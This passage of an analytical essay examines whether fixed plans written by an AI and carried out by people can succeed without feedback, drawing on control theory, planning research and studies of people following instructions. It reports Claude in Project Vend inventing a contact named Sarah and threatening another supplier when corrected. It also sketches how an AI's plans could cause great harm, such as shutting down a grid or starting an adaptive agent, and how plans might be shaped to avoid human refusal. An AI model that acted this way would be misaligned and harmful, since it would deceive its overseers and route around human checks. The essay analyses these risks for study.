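4. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain as that, so feedback has removed at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

In the second step the controller acts from a narrower set of possibilities than it started with, and an action may remove more entropy from there. Touchette and Lloyd therefore define ΔH(open) as the largest reduction from *any* starting distribution, even if the actual one allows less. For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is two bits of entropy. One machine tips the second box into the first and leaves the others alone. Another tips the third and fourth boxes into the first, and moves whatever was in the first two to the third and fourth. Either machine removes only half a bit if it is used without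 information about where the ball is. But a person who learns which pair of boxes holds the ball, which is one bit of information, can pick the machine that is sure to put it in the first box, and this removes all two bits. The bound allows this only because ΔH(open) includes the full bit that each machine can remove when the ball is known to be in the right pair.

A lamp that is certain to be on has zero entropy, just like one that is certain to be off, so low entropy doesn't guarantee success. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). The original bound doesn't limit how much a bit can be worth, since the tiger's location is one bit whether the prize is 10 or 10 million.

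### Wentworth's question

In *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* (2023), Wentworth conjectured a similar limit for optimization, in which each extra bit a system observes lets it perform at most one extra bit of optimization.

He defined bits of optimization by imagining that someone gives the system a goal at random and an onlooker sees only the outcome. The number of bits is the most the onlooker could learn about the goal. In the lamp example, a person who looks can leave the lamp on or off as instructed, so the onlooker learns one bit. A person who doesn't look leaves the lamp on or off at random, whatever the instruction, so the onlooker learns nothing. One bit of observation adds one bit of optimization, as Wentworth had conjectured.

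Wentworth then found a counterexample, with the help of a commenter. A communication channel can carry a million-bit message if the sender supplies the right 50-bit password, which is chosen at random, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average, compared with a million bits for a sender who knows it. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimization, and Wentworth concluded that the conjecture was false. He guessed that the real limit is roughly exponential, with each observed bit able to double the amount of optimization.

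The conjecture holds up much better if optimization means raising the chance of one particular success. Observing the 50-bit password raises a sender's chance of delivering a specific message from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, which is one doubling for each bit observed.

Suppose a policy can lead to only m different sequences of actions, depending on what the executor observes. Each sequence is a fixed plan, and whenever the policy succeeds, one of these plans would have succeeded in the same circumstances. The best of them must therefore succeed at least 1/m as often as the policy. Compared with the best fixed plan, one yes-or-no observation can at most double the chance of success, and k of them can multiply it by at most 2^k.

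A contingent plan that succeeds nine times in ten and uses three yes-or-no observations must contain a fixed list of actions that succeeds at least 11% of the time. An 11% chance of catastrophe is very large. With forty such observations, the guaranteed success rate falls below one in a trillion, and a fixed plan may almost never succeed.

The limit covers the chance of success but not how bad failure is. In the tiger problem, "open the left door" leads to the reward half the time, which is at least half as often as any policy could. It is still a terrible plan, because the other half of the time it leads to the tiger. People who lose little by failing, or who don't care how their failures harm others, need feedback much less than the person at the doors.

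Other measures can also give odd results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a case in which one candidate measure scores a system as having done no optimization, because almost all of the expected utility comes from avoiding a worst outcome that the system was certain to avoid anyway. A claim that one observation unlocks a given number of bits therefore means little without a stated measure.

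In *One Bit of Observation Can Unlock Many of Optimization* (2023), a forum user called dr_s replied to Wentworth. He accepted that a single bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization, but only if the world is already set up to allow it. A password is powerful because somebody built a system that accepts commands from whoever types it. Many such systems exist, including bank accounts and power station controls. If the source already knows the password, it can include the password in a fixed list of actions, and the executor doesn't need to observe anything.

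### Removing uncertainty without looking

The lamp's master switch makes observation unnecessary because it takes several starting states to the same final state. Someone lost in a dark corridor can do the same by walking. If they are at one of ten spots, each a step apart, and the wall stops them when they reach it, nine steps to the left will bring them to the left-hand wall wherever they began. This removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty about their position without any sensing.

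Roboticists have used the same idea to handle objects. Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, observed that many operations remove uncertainty about an object's position or shape by purely mechanical means. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped objects into a tray at random angles and tilted it. An object slides into walls, along them and into corners, which sometimes reduces the number of ways it could be lying. For some objects, such as the L-shaped Allen wrench LaValle describes in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a fixed sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. LaValle remarks that the idea may seem absurd at first, because a robot without sensors would appear only to become less certain as it moves things around.

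The plan contains no branches, but the object still responds differently depending on how it lies. For example, a wrench may slide past a corner or catch on it, depending on its orientation. The tray's walls thus replace the sensor and conditional step that a contingent plan would use. Erdmann and Mason describe this as using mechanical decisions in place of inquiries about the environment.

Finding the right sequence requires a good enough understanding of the mechanics. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that found sequences using a simple model of sliding, and ran its plans on a tray attached to an industrial robot arm. They reported that "sometimes the programs work". Peshkin and Sanderson (1988), in *Planning robotic manipulation strategies for workpieces that slide*, searched for sequences guaranteed to work despite uncertainty. One result was a way to design a series of fences across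 a conveyor belt that turn parts to the desired angle as they pass. The guarantee depends on parts sliding as the model predicts, so a sticky patch on the belt could still make the plan fail.

Outside the laboratory, actions that work from many starting points are often crude. A gardener who waters the whole bed needn't find out which plants are dry, and someone who floods a valley needn't know which houses are occupied. Precision usually requires information, and a plan that needn't avoid side effects can do without much of that information.

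### When a fixed plan gets most of the value

Even where feedback helps, it may not help much. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) studied how to pack a knapsack with items of known value but uncertain size. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in, and must stop when an item overflows the knapsack. That last item counts for nothing. The same mathematics describes someone choosing jobs to do before a deadline without knowing how long each will take.

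In one of their examples, the knapsack has a capacity of 1 and there are three items, each worth 1:

- Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability.
- Item 2 always has size 0.8.
- Item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability.

The best fixed plan packs them in the order 1, 2, 3. Item 1 always fits and item 2 fits half the time, so the plan's expected value is 1.5. A policy can pack item 1 and then check its size. If the size is 0.2, the policy packs item 2, which fits exactly. If it is 0.6, the policy tries item 3, which fits half the time. The policy's expected value is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, about 17% more than the fixed plan's.

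The *adaptivity gap* is the largest value that this ratio, V(policy)/V(fixed), can take across all versions of a problem. Dean and colleagues proved that it is at most 4 for the knapsack, so for any set of items, some fixed order achieves at least a quarter of the best policy's value. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) showed that the gap is at least 1.37, so the true figure is between 1.37 and 4.

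They also studied a harsher version in which the person loses everything if the knapsack overflows, much as a drone loses its samples if its battery runs out before it returns. Feedback matters more here, because with a fixed plan the person has to decide in advance when to stop. The gap is between 2 and 8.47. If the person may check the knapsack only once, the best plan with one check is worth at most 1.69 times the best fixed plan.

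These results don't hold for every task. In the tiger problem, the best fixed plan is worth zero and the best policy about 5, so no constant multiple of the plan's value reaches the policy's. Some problems have no sensible fixed plan at all. In an example from Dean and colleagues, a person buys storage bins cheaply before learning how large the items are, then has to buy more at a higher price for whatever doesn't fit. The second purchase depends on the sizes, so it can't be fixed in advance.

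A fixed plan does well on the knapsack problem partly because values add up and an unlucky item can't take the total below zero. It does much worse on tasks in which every step relies on the previous one. If each of forty steps works 95% of the time and the plan needs all of them, it succeeds only about 13% of the time. If the forty steps are separate jobs, someone working straight through the list can expect to complete 38. A fraudster who posts ten thousand identical letters has a plan of the second kind, because a recipient who throws one away doesn't affect the rest.

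### Time and opponents

Small errors in a plan's predictions may grow with every step. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to *chaotic* systems, in which nearby starting points move apart exponentially. If uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to keep it constant. Without feedback, someone who knows the starting point to one part in a thousand knows almost nothing about the state after ten steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately, to one part in a million, extends this by only ten steps.

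They simulated this with the *logistic map*, a short equation that calculates each number in a series from the previous one and can produce very irregular results. At the setting they used, the series has a resting point near 0.7355 but moves away from it at the slightest disturbance. At step 50, they switched on a controller that observed the current number and made small adjustments when that number came close to the resting point. The series stayed there until step 150, when they switched the controller off and the irregular swings returned immediately.

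A fixed plan can work over a long period when small errors grow slowly. For example, an almanac can list the times of sunrise for years ahead, and a person can build a wall from a drawing over many months. Small errors grow faster in markets, weather and political campaigns, so fixed plans are less reliable there.

Opponents cause a different difficulty because they choose their responses to make the plan fail. Suppose a list of forty chess moves has to anticipate the opponent's reply at every turn. Even if the opponent chooses at random between only two plausible replies each time, the chance of anticipating all forty is about one in a trillion. An opponent who has seen the list is even harder to beat, and in repeated rounds of rock, paper, scissors can win every time.

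However, an opponent can disrupt a fixed plan only if they have a chance to respond. A burglar's fixed plan may fail if the owner wakes up halfway through, but a plan that finishes before anyone notices faces no opponent in practice. A source that knows enough might also predict some people's responses well enough to write them into its plan, as one can with the chess program that always makes the same move in the same position.

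### How a fixed plan could do great harm

The most worrying fixed plans would therefore be short and aimed at targets that don't respond in time to stop them. They would rely on facts the source already knows, or on crude actions that work whatever the facts are. Examples could include a list of commands to shut down a power grid, written by something that knows the passwords, or a campaign of many separate attacks of which only a few need to succeed. But a ten-year plan to take over a country against determined resistance would run into unknown facts, accumulated errors and opponents. Even a long search for a better plan probably wouldn't overcome these problems unless the source could foresee the resistance in remarkable detail.

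A fixed list can get around these limits by starting something that adapts. If the rules allowed it, a beginner could win at chess with a one-step plan to give a grandmaster the chair. The plan has no branches and the beginner observes nothing, but the grandmaster reacts to every move. Similarly, a list of laboratory steps could end with the release of an organism that spreads and evolves, and a list of typed commands could end by starting a program that acts as an agent.

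How V(fixed) compares with V(policy) depends on which actions are available. If the only actions are chess moves, the best list is far weaker than the best policy, but if "start this chess program and let it play" is also an action, a list with a single entry can be as strong as the program. The mathematical limits on fixed plans apply only to feedback that passes through the person following the list, so they offer no protection when the list tells that person to start a system that uses feedback itself.

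## Writing reactions to observations into a plan

The author of a plan doesn't need to hand control to a separate adaptive system, because the text itself can say how to react. The difficulty is length. Suppose a plan has T steps, and after each step the executor makes one of o possible observations. The plan needs one instruction for the first step, o for the second, and o² for the third, since the right third step may depend on both earlier observations. The total is

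1 + o + o² + … + o^(T−1) = (o^T − 1)/(o − 1)

With ten possible observations and ten steps, this comes to 1,111,111,111 instructions, of which the executor would use only ten. Writing one every second without sleeping would take 35 years. An eleventh step would add ten billion instructions.

One way to shorten the plan is to cover fewer cases. Suppose there is a 95% chance after each step of seeing one of the three most likely observations. A plan with branches for only those three needs 29,524 instructions, but there is a 37% chance that, before the last step, the executor will observe something the plan doesn't cover.

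The author can also group observations that call for the same response. If a nurse needs to know only whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, ten possible readings become two, and the ten-step plan shrinks to 1,023 instructions. If the plan must distinguish all ten possible readings but uses only the latest one, it needs 91 instructions, one for the first step and ten for each of the others. But the executor may then treat two patients alike when their earlier readings called for different treatment.

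Finally, the author can replace the list with a program. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives the example of tossing a die until it shows six. This plan succeeds with probability 1, but no finite list of branches could replace it, because the number of tosses has no upper limit.

### The book of regulations

In 2021, Yudkowsky remarked that a book of regulations would need an unmanageable number of rules about what to do after each observation in order to be effective. One can build an argument on this remark about what a short plan must contain:

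1. The plan succeeds in a huge number of situations that call for different actions.
2. It is far too short to list an action for each of them.
3. For most situations, therefore, something must work out the action from the observations while people are carrying out the plan.
4. Working out an action that leads to the goal requires comparing possible actions by their predicted results.

Therefore, a short plan that succeeds across many unforeseen situations must contain a search at run time, or rely on one.

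The first three steps are sound if "something" can mean a rule in the text, the executor's own judgement, or the surroundings, such as the walls of the tray that turn an Allen wrench the right way round. The fourth step is wrong because a rule like "Switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21" covers every sequence of weather a house could face without requiring the person at the switch to compare anything.

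Yudkowsky's own example of a cat, which catches mice with little explicit search, also counts against the fourth step. In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he warned that someone could inspect every neuron for goal-directed reasoning and not find it. If that is true of a cat, a short set of written rules might also achieve a goal without a search.

### A machine that only looks things up

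A long enough text can imitate sophisticated reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined programmers writing down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer everything as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

A simple machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way after each remark. In another version, the programmers prepare one reply to each possible remark and arrange the replies as a tree, which is a contingent plan for a conversation.

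The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The same is true of search, since we can't tell from the record of a chess game whether anyone compared moves while playing.

Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers without any intelligence of its own. The person at the other end of the radio hears each question before answering it, but the machine's programmers never hear the questions. The book of replies differs from the telephone line in the same way. Block also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, taking White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the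 other game, so he appears brilliant while the grandmasters are really playing each other.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. This is a good defense of his argument against that claim, but it doesn't help with plans somebody might actually write and use.

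Block also considers adding a condition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth, but he thinks the condition is ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a machine with a large memory and a few tricks might qualify. People might not qualify if the system has to avoid it altogether, since human thinking may also become unmanageable when a problem gets long enough. He points out that the condition concerns what happens inside the system on either reading, so anyone who adds it has accepted that behavior isn't enough.

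### Whether a limit on length rules out the table

If a table can imitate an agent only by being enormous, perhaps any compact system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. The reference page *Agent structure problem* calls this idea a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on the question. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes the question as filtering a class of systems to keep only those that behave like agents, then checking whether the remaining systems are also built like agents. Behaving like an agent here means optimizing, and a system that hits a narrower target counts as more agentic.

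The other half of the question is harder to define. The open problems Altair lists include what "structure" could mean mathematically, what a planning module would look like and how it relates to search. His group's project ended before they could find and prove a theorem.

There has been more progress in excluding tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post written during an Altair fellowship, explains that a table with enough entries always needs a longer program than one that computes the answers, even if the entries are stored in the most efficient code. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. This doesn't exclude small tables, and it doesn't show that the shorter program is an agent, since long multiplication isn't one.

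Another post, *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, considers finite tables that give a single default action for every input they don't list. The conclusion in its title is much weaker than saying that a policy contains a model of the world and searches for good actions. It is still a conjecture that a compact system that behaves like an agent will usually do both.

The answer would matter for predicting what a plan does in new situations. *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with the structure of an agent will do so more generally. For example, a book of replies that beats twenty opponents may contain no useful reply to the twenty-first, while a player who compares moves at every turn can still choose one.

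### The dispute over universal plans

In the 1980s, robotics researchers argued over a practical version of this question. Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans* in 1987 for robots that work in unpredictable surroundings. A universal plan gives an action for every situation the robot might be in, so the robot only has to look at its situation and act. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around, knocking them over or moving them.

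Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be far too large. He counted them as follows:

1. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations, if every combination of readings is possible.
2. Even if the plan makes only one yes-or-no decision in each situation, there are 2^(2^n) different plans.
3. Suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of simple logic gates. There are far too few small circuits to represent all these plans.
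4. The circuit for a typical plan must therefore grow roughly in proportion to 2^n.

By his formula, a typical plan for 30 sensors needs at least 20 million gates, and one for 40 sensors needs about 15 billion.

Ginsberg thought good reactions depend on many details. If the baby keeps moving the first block while Ginsberg fetches the second, he might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His reaction would also depend on whose baby it was. He concluded that a robot in an uncertain world has "to look, to think, and only then to leap". But he didn't claim it was impractical to plan for every reasonably likely event, or even every vaguely likely one.

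David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary plans. He pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that make a much smaller circuit possible.

Ginsberg had offered a test case, which was to stack nine labelled blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be in more than 360,000 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labelled blocks, and showed it at work with 45 blocks, which can be in about 10^56 arrangements. It works roughly like this:

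1. Find the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find another block with the same label.
3. If there is anything on top of that block, put the topmost block on the table, and repeat until the block is clear.
4. Add the block to the new stack.
5. Move up one block in the original stack and start again from step 2, stopping when there are no more blocks.

The part of the program that makes these decisions has only 152 gates. It works in every arrangement because all the blocks go on the table, whether or not they are in the way.

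The 152 gates don't include the visual system that finds and tracks the blocks. Chapman admits that this system was unrealistic, because it read the positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained about an earlier solution whose sensors did much of the computing. But finding a block marked "e" doesn't involve comparing plans, however much circuitry it takes. Blockhead succeeds in a vast number of situations that nobody listed, without predicting the result of any move, so it shows that the fourth step of the book-of-regulations argument is false for some quite complicated tasks. However, nothing in Blockhead's five steps would lead it to lock the baby in the bathroom.

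Schoppers (1989) also replied, in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He described a universal plan as a cache, a store of reactions prepared in advance. A larger cache takes up more space but saves time when the robot has to respond, and he thought the time saved was worth the extra space. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg found some agreement. Both sides seemed to distinguish plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that cover only some situations, mainly by storing the results of earlier planning.

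Ginsberg's counting argument is correct about arbitrary plans, but Chapman's program shows that it needn't apply to a particular task. Whether a short set of reactions can work depends on whether similar situations call for similar actions. They usually do in block stacking, but in chess, as Ginsberg says, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move, so a short set of reactions is unlikely to work well. A plan for running a company would probably include both kinds of situation. A single rule might handle late deliveries for years, while the right response to a hostile takeover could depend on details that nobody thought to mention.

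### How hard it is to find a plan that reacts

A long plan is hard to write and read, and the source also has to find it. Rintanen studied how hard finding a plan can be. The task is to decide, from a short description of the possible starting states, the available actions and the goal, whether any plan is certain to reach that goal. The table shows how difficult the hardest cases are.

| What the executor can observe | Every action has one possible result | Actions can have several possible results |
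|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

The names stand for classes of problems, which computer scientists define by the time or memory that is enough to solve them:

- PSPACE: memory that grows as a fixed power of the length of the description.
- EXP: time that grows exponentially with that length.
- EXPSPACE: memory that grows exponentially with it.
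- 2-EXP: time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Each planning problem in the table is among the hardest in its class.

Partial observation makes planning harder because the planner has to keep track of every state the world might be in. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, but about 10^308 possible sets of states. At any moment, the states the executor can't rule out form one of those sets, and the plan may need a different action for each set.

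The table also shows that a plan without branches isn't necessarily easier to find. When actions have uncertain results, finding a plan is in EXP if the executor sees everything. If the executor sees nothing, the plan is a sequence of actions, but finding it is EXPSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard. The sequence has to work from every possible starting state, whatever happens on the way, like the tilts that leave a wrench in one position.

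Accepting some risk of failure can make planning harder. Rintanen cites a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence of actions, taken without observations, succeeds with at least a given probability, such as 90%. A longer sequence might always do a little better, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking.

These results show that no planner can be both quick and correct on every problem of this kind, except perhaps those in PSPACE, where the question is still open. They reveal little about any particular plan, because the hardest cases are puzzles built to imitate a computer with a huge memory, and a hospital or a business is unlikely to resemble one. Rintanen's main results also don't limit how long a plan may be or cover how hard it is to find one that is merely good. They therefore give no reason to doubt that a capable AI could write an effective contingent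 plan for an ordinary task.

### Reacting and comparing options

The heating rule, the chess book and Blockhead all go straight from what the executor observes to what to do next. A person following Shannon's chess procedure instead picks each move by comparing positions. The procedure's author may never have considered the position on the board or the move the person picks.

Of these four, only the chess procedure does any optimization that its author had not already done. Chapman's block-stacking program succeeded in arrangements he had never seen, but it did so by applying a method he had chosen once for all of them.

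The procedure is easier to adapt to a new aim than the book. If the player now wanted to lose as many pieces as possible, someone would have to find a new reply for every line in the book, but would only have to reverse the signs in the procedure's scoring formula. The comparisons at each turn would then produce the new moves.

A plan that uses search at run time isn't necessarily stronger than one that doesn't. A book filled in by a champion chess program would easily beat a beginner using Shannon's procedure, in any position the book covers. Search at run time isn't necessarily dangerous either, since a person following Shannon's procedure compares only legal moves. *Agents are dangerous* attributes the special danger of agents to general-purpose search, which can aim at anything their model of the world can represent. It adds that nobody knows how far this applies to systems that are only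 roughly structured like agents.

The wording of a written plan can set the range of options to be searched. "Choose whichever of these four prices has the highest forecast revenue" limits the search to four options, all of which a reader can check in advance. "Do whatever will most reliably keep our rival out of the market" leaves every option open. This twelve-word instruction might work in thousands of situations that its author never imagined. It contains no method for finding an answer, so the people who follow it would have to do any searching themselves.

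Chapman thought that most plans for people depend on this kind of help. He argued that because people can usually be relied on to act sensibly, a plan can be far simpler than the activity it describes, and needs instructions only where the right course isn't clear. A very short plan may succeed in many unforeseen situations because the people carrying it out are good at working out what to do.

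## What people do when they carry out machine-made instructions

Chapman had worked on this idea with Philip Agre, a colleague at MIT. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares two views of plans. In the first, a plan is a program. A clever planner specifies the steps, and a simple device performs them, checks only the conditions the planner told it to check, and hands control back if it gets into trouble. In the second, a plan is communication, like directions from a friend. The recipient has to work out what the plan means in their situation, and uses it as one of several sources of guidance as they keep deciding what to do next.

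If people treat plans as programs, it makes little difference whether an AI sends its plan to them or to a computer. But people who treat plans as communication partly determine the result themselves, and may be able to prevent a bad one.

### Directions to the subway

Agre lived three blocks from a subway station in Boston, and the route was hard to describe without a map. He and Chapman gave a single sentence of directions to three people who didn't know the area, and all three found the station. The directions included crossing Essex Street, which had no sign near that corner, and left out a fence they had to walk around, as well as a driveway and a parking lot that they could have mistaken for the "first right". The missing sign bothered them, but they went the right way. Agre and Chapman add that the directions depend on people having the sense to disobey them if, for example, the street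 is full of garbage or dangerous-looking people.

They also studied videotapes of pairs of people playing arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left immediately. She might wait until she reached a doorway, shoot a monster on the right first, or collect an energy pod and come back. If she could only turn right, she might assume her partner had mixed up the words, and turn right. Both players would still say she had followed the instruction.

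*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report by the Xerox anthropologist Lucy Suchman, made a similar argument about machines that instruct people. She argued that the meaning of an instruction depends on the situation in which someone follows it, so she considered the problem of settling that meaning in advance intractable. The report became an influential book in 1987. She wrote in the book that plans no more control actions than a map controls a traveler's movements, a passage Svein (2023) quotes in the lecture note *planer og situert handling*.

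People can have a lot of freedom in how they carry out a plan without having much influence over what it achieves. Agre's three walkers interpreted nearly every word of his directions for themselves and still ended up at the station he had chosen. Comparing a plan to a map therefore goes too far in many cases, because people using a map choose their own destination.

### How people help a plan succeed

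The walkers supplied missing detail when they went around the fence, and the player who turned right repaired a mistaken instruction. People also use judgement about what the plan is for. In another of Agre and Chapman's examples, someone going to the kitchen for a pen sees one on a desk just outside. A planner can easily write a branch for a closed kitchen door but can't list every lucky opportunity in advance. A person who knows the errand is to get a pen takes the one on the desk.

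All of this makes a plan more likely to work, whether its goal is good or bad. If people can fix four out of every five failures in the forty-step plan, whose steps each work 95% of the time, its chance of success rises from 13% to about 67%. The source doesn't have to foresee the failures, or even find out about them.

Refusal can stop the plan, but most of the judgement people exercised in these examples helped someone else reach their goal. Judgement alone therefore doesn't make people a safeguard, although they are often described as one because of it.

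### Speaking a chat bot's words

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) studied people acting almost as hardware. A person talks face to face with someone else while repeating aloud the words they hear through a hidden earpiece. Trained speakers can do this with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, better known for his obedience experiments, tried it in the late 1970s with people supplying the words. He once had 11- and 12-year-old children repeat his answers in interviews with teachers, and none of the teachers noticed.

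Corti and Gillespie used chat bots to supply the words instead, and called the resulting combination an "echoborg". They ran three studies:

- In the first, with 82 participants, questioners had to tell a chat bot from a human. All 21 who read the replies on a screen got it right, as did 18 of the 20 who heard people speak them. But the average rating of how human the chat bot seemed rose from 2.1 out of 10 on the screen to about 4 when a person spoke its words.
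- In the second, 58 participants had to decide whether someone was really passing on a chat bot's words or making up their own and pretending. The words always came from a chat bot. Eleven of the 30 people who read them on a screen thought the other person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who met a speaker.
- In the third, 41 participants thought they were having an ordinary conversation with a stranger. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with only 3 of the 20 who had met a speaker.

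Fifteen of those 20 people suspected that the speaker was acting or following a script, but most of them didn't suspect a machine. The chatbots of the time were poor at conversation, so a modern language model would probably arouse less suspicion.

These studies provide little evidence about how willing people are to obey a machine, because the speakers were graduate students whom the researchers had trained to repeat the words. In the second and third studies, a researcher in another room typed what each participant said into the chat bot, shortened it when necessary, and read the reply into a microphone. The chat bot did nearly all the adapting by choosing a new reply at each turn, and people did the hearing and speaking.

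Corti and Gillespie (2016) later studied the people on the other side of the conversation, who were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding if the chat bot replied on a screen or if they knew that its words were machine-made. An AI that works through people might therefore get more help from outsiders than it would if they knew they were dealing with a machine, although the study only measured attempts to clear up misunderstandings.

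### Warehouse packers and their boxes

People at work can depart from instructions more freely. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box.

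Sun and colleagues identified two kinds of reason why workers departed from the software's instructions. Sometimes workers had information that the software lacked and had a better solution. Other times they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of an order with many items or unusual shapes, which may take a lot of patience to fit into a box that is just big enough in theory.

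The researchers then wrote software that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box, and prescribed a larger box for them from the start. For two weeks in 2018, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software, covering 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

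The workers followed the instructions for about 94% of packages. If people departed from each step of a forty-step plan at the same rate, and independently, they would carry out the whole plan exactly as written only about 9% of the time. But a worker who takes a larger box still packs the order, so the experiment measured how often people changed the way they did a task. It gives no estimate of how often they would reject the task's goal.

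Workers also departed from difficult instructions much more often than from easy ones, which the average doesn't show. With the old software, they switched boxes for nearly a third of the packages where the researchers expected trouble. The workers were adapting the plan at the packing table, and the new software made some of this unnecessary by giving them the box they would have chosen anyway. That helped everyone, but if a source of instructions can learn where people will depart from them, it may also be able to learn where people will refuse, and write its plans to avoid refusals. The warehouse experiment didn't test this.

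### When people lack the skill

Sometimes people are willing to do a task but can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The trial ran from June to August 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

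All 153 participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then chose 77 at random to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked language models for the other 76. Both groups could use ordinary internet resources such as Google and YouTube.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. Because so few people succeeded, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

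Other results were more favorable to the models. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference was also not statistically significant. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the group with models had a higher completion rate. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

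People with access to the models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. They could get new advice as the work went on, but they had to decide what to ask, judge the answers and do the physical work themselves. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show how much people could do with later ones.

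A much smaller experiment in robot programming, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), gave a different result. Two teams of four Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, accomplished more and took about half as long. With such small teams, individual abilities could account for much of the difference. Programming may also depend less on manual skill, since a person can run code that a model writes without reproducing it by hand.

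### A shop with a model in charge

Also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude decided what to stock and what to charge, and answered messages from its customers, who worked at Anthropic. When the shop needed restocking or inspecting, Claude emailed Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work for an hourly fee.

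Claude did most of the adapting, often badly. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it began taking orders for "specialty metal items". It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also said it had discussed restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claude threatened to find another restocking service.

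In the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude, gave it better tools and told it to check prices and delivery times before making promises. The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. People still had to step in, as Anthropic describes:

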